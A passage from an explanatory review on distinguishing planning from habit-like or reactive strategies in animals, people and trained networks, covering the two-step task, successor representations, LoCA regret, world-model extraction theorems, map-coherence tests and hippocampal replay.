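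The task has another weakness as a test for trained agents. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) found in simulations that planning does not improve performance on it, because so much depends on chance. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, a planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8 per cent. So training an agent for reward on this version would do little to favour planning. Akam and colleagues also simulated a simpler version, with one action in each second-stage state and usual transitions on 80 per cent of trials. One state gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials in this version, and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

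### Habits that look like planning

The simpler version made planning worthwhile, but it also made planning easier to mimic. A model-free learner that ignored the transitions showed the same interaction between reward and transition as a planner. When the learner's stored values clearly favour one choice, that choice is usually correct, and correct choices produce more wins after usual transitions and more losses after rare ones. The learner then repeats the choice because it already preferred it. Akam and colleagues could remove this false sign of planning by adjusting the statistical analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

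Their main objection is harder to answer. The analysis assumes that a model-free learner sees every first-stage choice as the same situation, but an agent may also remember how the last trial ended. Akam and colleagues simulated a "reward-as-cue" agent that treats each combination of last state and last outcome as a separate situation. Model-free learning then gives it four rules:

- After a win in state a, choose A.
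- After a win in state b, choose B.
- After no win in state a, choose B.
- After no win in state b, choose A.

These rules match the planner's choice in every row of the table above. The agent doesn't represent where A or B leads, and once it has learned the rules, it doesn't need to update any values when the good state changes. It is a reactive policy with a one-trial memory. An experimenter can distinguish it from a planner because only the last trial affects its choices, whereas a planner's choices also depend on earlier trials, with gradually less weight on older ones.

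This check doesn't detect a "latent-state" agent either. Such an agent assumes that either a or b is currently the good state and updates the probability of each after every trial. A win in b is four times as likely if b is the good state, so if the agent starts undecided and wins in b, the probability that b is good rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The agent then follows a fixed rule, usually choosing A if a is probably good and B if b is. Since it accumulates evidence over many trials, its behaviour looks very much like planning, and it won about as often as the planner. It has a world model in the sense that it keeps a record of the environment's hidden state, but it never uses a transition function to compare A with B. Akam and colleagues could tell the two agents apart by fitting both models to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials. Experiments usually produce much less data, and the subject's real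 strategy may match neither model exactly.

Akam and colleagues doubted that such habits explain the original human results, because those participants did only about 200 trials and knew the structure of the task, while the useful regularity becomes apparent only after the good state has changed many times. Habits may play a larger role after longer practice. A demanding second task normally weakens the planner's pattern in people, but it no longer did so after substantial extra training, as one would expect if a habit had replaced the planning. A trained network usually has far more practice than any of these people, so the objection that habit can look like planning is stronger for networks.

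### Networks trained on the task

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the two-step task with a model-free method. At each step, the network received its last action and reward as well as the current observation. The chances of reward changed, so the network had to learn during each episode which state was more likely to give a reward. This is called meta-learning because slow changes to the weights produce a faster learning process in the network's hidden state. The researchers then froze the weights, so any adaptation during the test had to come from the hidden state.

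The frozen networks behaved like planners. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) had reported the same result from an earlier version of the experiment and noted that Akam's objection might apply. In the 2018 experiment, trials further back also influenced the networks' choices. This excludes the reward-as-cue rules but not the latent-state strategy, which fitted the choices of the network Wang and colleagues analysed about as well as planning did.

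In the conference poster *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Ji-An and Mattar (2022) compared the two explanations more closely in their own networks. Both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state model's trial-by-trial predictions were consistent with the networks' choice probabilities. The networks' internal activity also moved closer to a latent-state representation as training continued. These networks, trained with a model-free method, therefore showed the choice pattern expected of a planner but apparently did not plan.

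One reply is to change the task so that the habit stops working. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, gave mice a version in which the transition probabilities also reversed from time to time. After a reversal, a win on the left no longer favours the same choice, so a fixed rule fails, but a planner that keeps updating its transition model can still cope. The mice behaved very differently in this version than they did with fixed transitions, which suggests that the two versions encourage different strategies.

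The change should also make a planner more likely to repeat its choice after a usual transition, because the transition confirms its belief about where that choice leads. The interaction between reward and transition should become weaker. Across more than 230,000 trials, the 17 mice did tend to repeat choices after usual transitions, and the interaction on the most recent trial disappeared. The best-fitting model combined planning with model-free learning, forgetting and a tendency to repeat past actions.

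Reversals make a habit harder to learn but don't rule it out. The mouse task had six combinations of reward probabilities and transitions (three sets of probabilities and two of transitions). An agent that inferred which combination applied could store a suitable choice for each one. Announcing the reversals makes this easier. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes simulations of the two-step task in which an explicit cue accompanied each reversal. If the cue identifies the current transitions, a table of eight rules is enough, one for each combination of cue, last state and last outcome.

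### The successor representation

Another way to imitate planning is to store a forecast instead of a rule. In the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, an agent learns how often it can expect to visit each state after taking an action, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, a, s′) = E[ 1(s₁ = s′) + γ·1(s₂ = s′) + γ²·1(s₃ = s′) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π ]

Here E is the expected value, and 1(s₁ = s′) equals 1 if the next state is s′ and 0 otherwise. The forecast assumes that the agent follows its policy π after the first action. If R(s′) is the reward for entering s′, the value of the action is a sum over all states:

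Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

Suppose a rat at a junction can go left through one corridor to box X, or right through another to box Y. X contains 10 units of food and Y contains 5. With γ = 0.9, the forecast for going left has a 1 for the left corridor, a 0.9 for X and a 0 for Y. Going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going right is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An experimenter then puts the rat directly into X, where it finds only 2 units. The stored forecast stays the same, but the new reward makes going left worth 1.8, so the rat goes right on its next run. It adapts immediately without imagining the trip. A rat that uses this mechanism can also pass a devaluation test. The mechanism can explain latent learning too, because a rat can learn the forecast while it wanders through a maze without food.

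Now suppose the boxes contain their original amounts, but the experimenter rearranges the corridors so that the left one leads to Y and the right one to X. The rat starts in each corridor and walks to the end, so it learns where both now lead. This corrects its forecasts for the corridors but not for the junction. Its forecast for going left at the junction still has 0.9 for X, so the rat goes left expecting a value of 9 and gets only 4.5. A planner with a step-by-step model would go right, because it would combine the fact that going left leads to the left corridor with the fact that the left corridor now leads to Y. The chaining condition requires combining steps in this way. The successor representation doesn't meet it because its forecast merges the steps, so when one step changes, the rat needs further experience to correct its forecasts for earlier states.

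In the two-step task, the successor representation makes the same choices as the planner. Its forecast for A is 0.7 for state a and 0.3 for state b, and weighting their values, 0.5 and 0.6, by these numbers and adding the results gives 0.53 again. The forecast and the transition model contain the same numbers because only one transition separates the first choice from the state that gives the reward. Even without Akam's objection, the planner's pattern of choices would show action dependence and use in choice, but not chaining.

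Wang and colleagues also gave a meta-trained network a task that required longer sequences of moves. The task had 32 states with two actions in each, and the transitions never changed. The rewards took one of about 1.4 billion arrangements in each episode, and the network received the arrangement as input. It had five steps to process this input and then made five moves. On arrangements it had not seen in training, it came close to the best possible score. It also did better than an agent that used a successor representation and an agent that took the shortest path to the largest reward.

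This is stronger evidence of multi-step planning than the two-step results. There were far more arrangements than training episodes, so the network could not have memorised an answer for each one. But it had learned to act on a single map, and the researchers did not test whether it could use a transition that had changed.

### Adapting to a local change

Some tests measure how quickly an agent that learns of a small local change adjusts its behaviour everywhere the change matters. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such measure, the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) regret, using a grid of 25 by 4 squares with an exit at each end. At first one exit gives 4 points and the other gives 2, and the agent trains until its estimates settle. By then it heads for the 4-point exit from most of the grid. The researchers then lower that exit's reward to 1 and start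 the agent only in the area around it, behind a one-way passage, so it discovers the change without seeing the rest of the grid. Finally, they let it train from starting squares across the grid. A good planner should head for the 2-point exit immediately.

At regular intervals, the researchers measure the fraction f of test runs from the middle of the grid that reach the exit that is now better. The regret adds up the shortfalls:

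regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the result of test i, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. With a test every 1,000 steps and results of 0, 0.5 and then always 1, the regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 steps.

An agent that learned a full table of transitions and rewards and then recomputed all its values had a regret of zero. Its regret stayed at zero when its learning was slowed or irrelevant features were added to the states. An agent with the same kind of model but much weaker planning, which updated only the value of the current square, had a regret of about 1,700 steps. The model-free methods Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning needed about 14,900 and 39,500 steps.

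Models that predict several steps at once did badly. In a separate comparison, a model that predicted the state five steps ahead had a regret of about 34,800 steps, compared with about 1,700 for a model that predicted one step ahead. The five-step prediction depends on what the agent used to do during those steps, so it still leads the agent towards the old exit. A successor representation has the same weakness, because its forecasts depend on the old policy. It adapts easily to a change in rewards only if the change doesn't require different choices later on.

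The researchers also tested two deep-learning agents, MuZero and PlaNet, on a modified version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Both agents learn a model and use it to search for good actions. PlaNet failed to learn the task, so the researchers could not measure its regret. MuZero's best result was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ). MuZero adapted faster, but not immediately, and doubling the number of simulations before each move made little difference. Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that parts of MuZero that depend on its past behaviour slowed its adaptation. The agent in the ring maze that searched two moves ahead and then relied on an outdated score failed for a similar reason. MuZero simulates before it acts, so we cannot conclude from a regret above zero that an agent only reacts.

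A regret of zero doesn't prove decision-time planning either. A Dyna-style agent could update its whole policy after discovering the lower reward, then only react when the test begins. The LoCA regret also measures an agent that keeps learning. A network with frozen weights can use new information about its environment only if it arrives through the network's input or hidden state.

### Psychological tests for language models

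Researchers have also presented the two-step task to language models in words. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) judged GPT-3's choices to be model-based. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments and used the two-step task to score their "model-basedness". The commercial models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored much higher than people. Larger models tended to score higher. Prompts that told a model to take a step back before choosing also encouraged model-based behaviour, so the score depends partly on the prompt.

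Much stronger models have replaced the ones tested, so these results are now of historical interest. They are still hard to interpret, because a language model can read the earlier trials in its prompt and so has all the information it needs to follow the reward-as-cue rules or infer the latent state.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines Centaur, a language model fine-tuned by its developers on people's choices in psychology experiments. Such a model can reproduce the planner's pattern simply because the people it learned to predict showed it. The paper therefore looks beyond the choices and lists the components an agent's architecture must have to perform the two-step task: gradual learning from feedback, evaluation of first-stage actions using the transition structure, and memory of the first choice until the outcome. Looking for components is a sensible response to the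 limits of behavioural evidence. However, the requirement about transitions is too strong, because Akam's latent-state agent performs the task as well as a planner without ever evaluating an action by where it leads.

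## Recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices

Akam's latent-state agent needed no transition function because the two-step task poses the same problem on every trial. An agent that has to pursue many different goals in one environment has fewer such shortcuts. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalized this idea by proving that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, an experimenter can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. They use "world model" to mean an approximation of the transition function, whereas Li and colleagues' formal definition covers only states.

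### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities, and at least two actions. The agent must always observe the current state and be able to get from any state to any other. Sokoban doesn't meet this last requirement, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

The experimenter gives the agent goals instead of a reward function. The simplest goal is to reach one of a set of states, either now, at the next step or eventually. Several such sub-goals can form a sequence, which the agent must complete in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. A composite goal contains alternative sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any of them. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair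 is likely to go wrong, the robot does better to look for the engineer.

The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, always the same one for the same input. It doesn't have to be optimal, but for every goal up to depth n it must satisfy a regret bound:

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest achievable probability of success)

With δ = 0.3, for example, the agent succeeds at least 70 per cent as often as the best possible agent. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture.

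### The extraction, step by step

In a version of the ring maze with no exit and a slippery floor, a move east from square 1 reaches square 2 with probability 0.7, and otherwise the agent stays on square 1. An experimenter who can see only the agent's choices can estimate this probability as follows.

1. The experimenter fixes a number of attempts, say ten, and a threshold k.
2. The agent receives a composite goal. It must return to square 1 and try to go east ten times, and it must either reach square 2 at most k times or reach it more than k times. Each alternative requires a different first move.
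3. The experimenter records only the first move, which reveals the alternative that the agent has chosen.
4. The experimenter repeats the question with larger values of k until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k", and divides the k at the switch by the number of attempts.

The number of successes in ten attempts follows a binomial distribution, so the best answers are easy to calculate:

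| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |

An optimal agent switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, giving an estimate from 0.6 to 0.8. To recover the whole transition function, the experimenter repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

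If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the goal depth. Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the first move adds one, so 30 attempts make a goal of depth 61. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.3, the error is at most √(0.42 / (60 × 0.7)) = 0.1 at depth 61 and 0.032 at depth 601. Depth can also make up for poor performance. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), the error is still at most 0.084 at depth 601, provided the agent meets that standard on every goal. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. However, an error of 0.03 is large for a transition with a probability of 0.01, so a competent agent may encode nothing about rare transitions.

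### Immediate goals

The theorem requires goals of more than one step, and Richens and colleagues prove a second result that explains why. If an agent is optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next action, but may fail at all others, we can't infer limits on any transition probability from its choices. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the target states. For example, if all actions had the same effect, every choice would be optimal, whether the probability of reaching the target was 0.1 or 0.9.

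This result also counts against using the extraction as a test for simulation, because the extraction can miss an agent that simulates one step ahead. Such an agent could use a perfect transition model to predict the outcome of every available action before each move, but if it pursued only immediate goals, its choices would not reveal the transition probabilities.

### Experiments

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in an environment with 20 states, five actions and randomly generated transition probabilities. They had the agent choose between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures, and varied the lengths of the runs. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement.

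With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals of depth 10 and 0.032 for depth 100. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced it only to 0.031. With 500 steps of experience, the error stayed near 0.16 even for deep goals, probably because the agents had learned the environment badly. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the extraction worked well on average. Nayebi (2026) later proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that low average regret over the test goals is enough for such a guarantee.

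The extraction program had no access to the transition probabilities these agents had estimated, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from choices. But because the agents were model-based, it doesn't show that an agent without an explicit model acquires one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides evidence on that question from model-free agents that learned to bring the fingertip of a simulated two-joint arm to four target positions. The experimenters extracted a model of the arm from the agents' action values instead of their choices. Because an action's value depends on the state it leads to, someone who knows the rewards and the action values for several goals can work backwards to the next state that fits them all. A new policy trained on the extracted model was close to optimal on all three test tasks, and agents that performed better tended to yield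 more accurate models. A Q-learner can thus contain a good transition model even if it chooses actions only by comparing values.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never randomise and always see the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For an agent that randomises, the experimenter looks for the threshold at which "at most k" becomes the more probable first choice. This method works only if δ is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every question would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing about the environment.

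With n now standing for the number of attempts and L for the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), the new bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n

For the same P = 0.7 and δ = 0.3, the error is at most 0.19 with 30 attempts and 0.048 with 300, compared with 0.1 and 0.032 for an agent that never randomises.

The bound also holds if the agent sees only part of the state, or nothing useful at all. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive, since an agent that can't tell one square from another seems unable to know the maze. The bound still holds because the test goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will sooner or later return to square 1 and go east, as often as the goal requires, and no other way of moving gives it a better chance of success. The agent only needs knowledge for its first choice, when it must know which alternative is more likely. The experimenter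 also describes the goals in terms of the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. The new proof uses only two alternatives per goal, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

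### A table that would pass

This account of random movement makes it easy to design an agent that passes the extraction without simulating anything. For the slippery ring, the agent needs a table and a random number generator. The table has 2,560 entries, one for each combination of 8 squares, 4 moves, 8 possible next squares and 10 thresholds (0 to 9). Each entry contains only the correct first move for one test goal. The agent makes that move and then moves at random.

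The agent performs optimally on every test goal, and the experimenter can recover the transition function as precisely as ten attempts allow. But the agent only looks up an entry before its first move, and it ignores the goal after that. Like the simple lookup table in the original maze, it imagines no steps that an experimenter could change. The designer calculated the answers beforehand, and the experimenter reconstructs the probabilities from them. The policy contains the information in a transition model, but no part of the agent uses that information to predict anything.

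The theorem requires competence at all goals up to a given depth, not only at the test goals. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical table could cover them all. This rules out a literal table for a general agent, but the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of goals, so the extraction alone cannot exclude a table. A compact agent need not simulate either. It could store a transition probability of 0.7, multiply it by ten and choose by comparing the result with k, without simulating a single attempt. General competence therefore makes some compact encoding of the environment likely, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses that encoding to simulate actions before choosing one.

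### The authors' reading and some replies

Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the theorem proves the existence of a model "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use", and give planning as an example of a use. They put the result more strongly in a discussion heading, "No model-free path to general agents", and in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*. These phrases are accurate only if "model" means information about the environment. The theorem does not rule out producing a general agent by model-free training, though such an agent would contain the transition probabilities in some form.

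*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) discusses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep doing well when someone alters the mechanisms of their environment. An experimenter can recover a causal model from such an agent's choices, but Levine points out that the agent might not represent that model internally. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes the stronger theorem that some researchers hope for. It would show that a system that reliably steers the world into a small range of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process, whereas the extraction theorem concerns behaviour.

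Some recent results address the agent's internal state more directly by asking what it must remember. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that the extraction theorems apply to an agent that already knows which task it faces. An agent that has to infer its task from experience must hold the relevant information in memory. Nayebi proves a result of this kind for agents that bet on future observations. Suppose two histories favor opposite bets, both with good odds, but leave the agent's memory in the same state. The agent will then bet badly after at least one of them. Low regret therefore requires the memory to distinguish such histories, though the agent could still have a stored bet for each memory state.

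Nayebi also shows that even a perfectly recovered transition function isn't generally enough to answer strict counterfactual questions. Suppose moves east and south each succeed half the time. In one maze, a hidden event blocks both moves or neither. In another, it always blocks exactly one. The transition probabilities are the same, but after a failed move east, a move south would have failed in the first maze and succeeded in the second. An agent's answers to the test goals can't show which outcome it would expect.

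Richens and colleagues object to experiments that alter a network's internal states. In these experiments, a decoded state counts as part of a world model if changing it changes the agent's behaviour in a consistent way. Richens and colleagues argue that this comes close to assuming that the agent already has a causal model. Their objection is strong if an experimenter takes consistent behaviour for granted, but weaker if the experimenter predicts the new behaviour in advance and the prediction could fail, as with the changed square in the ring maze.

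### Is the map coherent?

The extraction gives reliable probabilities only if the agent is competent at the test goals. Another approach is to check whether a network's outputs fit any single map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with the Manhattan driving directions mentioned earlier. They trained transformers on sequences of turns through a street map with 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed with randomly varied street lengths, and a third from random walks.

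All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they proposed was legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time. To show that a high rate of legal moves proves little, Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

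They therefore used two stricter tests. The compression test gives the network two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, and checks whether it allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are possible in only one of them. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on both tests.

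Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks with detours. At each turn, they had a fixed probability of replacing the network's choice with a random legal one, and they made sure that the destination remained within reach. Press accounts inaccurately describe this as closing one per cent of the streets.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
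|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with variations | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their map included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain these features.

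These results are consistent with the extraction theorem, which requires competence at composite goals with several steps. The networks had learned only to reach a single destination. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time, so a network can perform extremely well on a narrow set of goals and still have an incoherent map.

The random-walk network is harder to interpret. It failed half of the compression test but handled detours almost perfectly until they affected most turns. It may have learned enough of the map to work out a new route from wherever it ended up. But random walks contain every kind of wrong turn, followed by a legal route to the destination, while shortest routes contain almost none. A reactive policy could have learned from those examples how to continue after a detour, without predicting where any turn would lead.

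## Networks with built-in imagined trajectories, compared with brain recordings

Researchers can find out what a test detects by applying it to an agent whose method they already know. The lookup table and the tree search in the ring maze served this purpose, but neither learned anything. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) gave a network the ability to simulate and let it learn when to do so. They compared the network with people who solved the same kind of maze and with recordings from rat brains.

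### A network that can stop and think

The maze is a four-by-four grid of squares with walls between some of them. The edges wrap around, so an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the opposite side. Each episode lasts 20 seconds and has a new arrangement of walls and a new hidden goal. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it is moved to a random square and has to return to the goal, as many times as it can before the episode ends.

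The network has 100 recurrent units, whose activations form its hidden state. At each step it receives its location, its last action and reward, the positions of the walls and the elapsed time. It can then move one square, which takes 400 milliseconds, or perform a rollout, which takes 120. A rollout has six steps:

1. The network settles on the square where, by its own prediction, the goal is most likely to be.
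2. It samples an action from its policy without carrying it out.
3. A small predictive network, trained alongside the policy, takes the hidden state and the imagined action and predicts the next square.
4. The main network processes this square as if it had arrived there, which produces an imagined hidden state, and samples another action.
5. The rollout ends when it reaches the imagined goal or after eight imagined moves.
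6. The network goes back to its real location and earlier hidden state. It receives an extra input that lists the imagined actions and reports whether they reached the goal.

This design guarantees four of the five conditions. The rollout represents squares where the agent isn't, each predicted square depends on the imagined action, and each prediction starts from the previous one. If an experimenter changed an imagined square, the later ones would change too. The fifth condition, that the agent uses rollouts to choose its actions, depended on training, because the researchers did not specify when the network should perform rollouts or how it should respond to them. A rollout takes 0.3 times as long as a move, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more time than that on average.

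Each network trained for eight million episodes on mazes drawn from about 273 million possible ones, so most of the test mazes were new to it. After the researchers froze the weights, the networks performed a rollout on about 30 per cent of their steps, most often at the start of a trial and far from the goal. Smaller networks often performed more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size performed fewer as training continued. An agent may therefore simulate often early in training and mostly react later, even though it can still simulate.

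### What a rollout changes

To test whether the networks used rollouts to choose actions, the researchers interrupted them just after they first found the goal. They forced each network to perform a fixed number of rollouts, then let it return to the goal without any more. The routes became shorter as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. Extra processing might have helped whatever the rollouts contained, so the researchers repeated the test with the rollout results set to zero, and the improvement was much weaker. Guez and colleagues had counted a benefit from extra thinking time in Sokoban as a sign of planning, and this control offers a way to check the source of such a benefit.

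The researchers also tested the effect of single rollouts. Starting from the same maze, location and hidden state, they sampled rollouts until they had one that reached the goal and one that did not. The network became more likely to take a rollout's first action if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it did not. Its choice therefore depended on the imagined outcome as well as the imagined action.

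Since the weights were frozen, a rollout could only affect the policy through the hidden state h. Jensen and colleagues compared its effect with a policy-gradient step, which model-free training normally uses to adjust weights after real experience:

Δh ∝ (R − b) ∇ₕ log P(τ)

Here τ is the imagined sequence of actions, P(τ) is its probability under the current policy, R measures how good its outcome was, and b is a baseline. The hidden state moves in the direction that makes the sequence more likely if R is above b, and in the opposite direction if R is below b. The next rollout comes from the improved policy. Jensen and colleagues expect this to be the main reason repeated rollouts help, though they did not test whether the network also remembers and compares several imagined routes.

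### Thinking times in people

Jensen and colleagues analysed data from 94 people who did the maze task online. They estimated how long each person thought before a move by allowing for the time needed to see the maze and press a key. They measured that time in episodes that showed the best route on screen. People thought longest before the first move of a trial and when they were far from the goal. The networks also performed the most rollouts in these situations.

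The researchers made the networks follow each person's path and recorded the probability of a rollout at every new square. This probability had a correlation of 0.186 with the person's thinking time, lower than the correlation of 0.272 for distance to the goal alone. When the researchers controlled for distance, the correlation between rollout probability and thinking time fell to 0.070, which was still above chance.

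This is weak evidence that people perform rollouts, because any method that takes longer for longer routes would produce most of the pattern, and the network accounts for only a little of the rest.

### Replay in rats

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, which fire when an animal is at particular locations. When a rat in a maze stops moving, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through the maze. Neuroscientists call this replay.

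Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings that John Widloski and David Foster had made from three rats in 37 sessions, with 187 to 333 neurons per session. Each session had a new arrangement of walls and a new "home" well that provided chocolate milk. After each visit home, the rat had to find another well, chosen at random, before it could return. The researchers trained a decoder to estimate the rat's location from neural activity during movement. They then applied it to activity recorded while the rat stood still, and counted a decoded path as a replay if it began at the rat's location and passed through at least three adjacent squares.

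Replays crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home well more often. When a replay was successful, meaning it reached the home well without crossing a wall, the rat's next move matched the replay's first step with a probability of 0.622. For unsuccessful replays, the probability was 0.403. This difference disappeared when the rat was about to search for the random well and could not know which replays were successful.

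The same difference appeared in the network, where rollouts are known to influence the policy. But even before a rollout, the network was slightly more likely to take the first action of a successful rollout than of an unsuccessful one, because its existing policy produced both the rollouts and the actions. The rat result is ambiguous for a similar reason. A rat that already intends to go home might replay the route and then follow it, even if the replay has no effect on its choice.

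The researchers therefore looked at occasions when a rat produced at least three replays before moving. If each replay improves the policy, later replays should reach home more often, and they did. The increase from the first replay to the third was clear (p = 0.009), but the increase from the first to the second was less certain (p = 0.068). Part of this pattern could arise because an animal stops replaying after a success. In the network, the researchers removed this problem by drawing a second rollout each time and using it only to measure how good the policy was. They could not do this with rats, but the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway, which gave them less reason to stop early.

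### Does replay serve memory or choice?

Replay may instead help the brain preserve memories. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats chose between maze arms, some of which gave shocks. Nearly all replays happened at the main reward site between trials, and very few where the rats chose an arm. Safe arms were also not replayed more than shock arms. The researchers concluded that replay was unlikely to underlie route planning. Location alone is weak evidence for this, because an animal could plan its next route while it waits at the reward site. The similar replay of safe and shock arms is also inconclusive, since a planner has to consider bad options to reject them.

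Other results also count against replay having a role in choice. In *Fast Sequences of Non-spatial State Representations in Humans* (2016), Kurth-Nelson, Economides and colleagues found rapid sequences in people's brain activity that ran in reverse. These sequences contained the path the person chose next no more often than expected by chance. Jensen and colleagues used this study to estimate that a rollout takes 120 milliseconds, so the estimate comes from sequences that may not be plans. They also cite two rat studies that challenge their view. Anna Gillespie and colleagues concluded in 2021 that replay reflects past experiences, not a plan for the next choice. In 2019, Alyssa Carey and colleagues found that changing the value of rewards shifted replay away from the outcome the rats preferred.

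*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that replay serves both planning and memory preservation in the same people. The study used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Participants alternated between two separate environments. In each, two different starting screens led to the same pair of paths, whose rewards drifted over time. If the starting screen had changed since their last visit to that environment, participants had to apply what they had learned from the other screen. Replay of the current environment's paths before a choice was stronger in these cases than when the screen was the same. After participants saw their reward, replay was stronger for paths in the other environment that they had visited less recently, as one would expect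 if replay preserved memories.

This links replay to situations where planning helps, but the planning measure combined both available paths, so it doesn't show that replay determined which one a person chose. In a review, *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) found support for roles in both memory and planning, along with inconsistencies in the data. Another review, Pfeiffer's *The content of hippocampal “replay”* (2018), adds that replay may be a by-product of how groups of neurons already connect, with no function of its own.

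Changing the activity of place cells and observing the effect on behaviour is a more direct test. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) used light to activate a few place cells that represented important locations in a virtual environment. This was enough to bias what the animals did in a spatial memory task. Place representations can therefore influence action, but the experiment did not test whether altering one step of a replay changes the later steps and the choice.

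### Representing a place the rat is not in

Other experiments avoided the problem of interpreting spontaneous activity by rewarding rats for producing it. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, placed rats on a ball-shaped treadmill surrounded by a virtual arena. The rats first ran to a series of visible goals while a decoder was trained to estimate their location from hippocampal activity. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill, so only this activity could cause movement in the arena.

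In one task, the decoded location set the rat's position on the display. Trials took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 when the rats ran, and decoding and smoothing accounted for a few seconds of the difference. The same paths would have taken much longer to reach randomly shuffled goals, so the rats were not just wandering through their mental map. The rats stayed still in 10 of 161 trials and reached the goal in all 10.

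In the other task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and the decoded location controlled an object. The rat received a reward for as long as the object touched the goal. The researchers found 38 periods of at least eight seconds in which the rat did not move the treadmill, and in 34 of them it brought the object to the goal or held it there. The longest of the 38 periods lasted 44 seconds. Three rats learned these tasks and a fourth failed.

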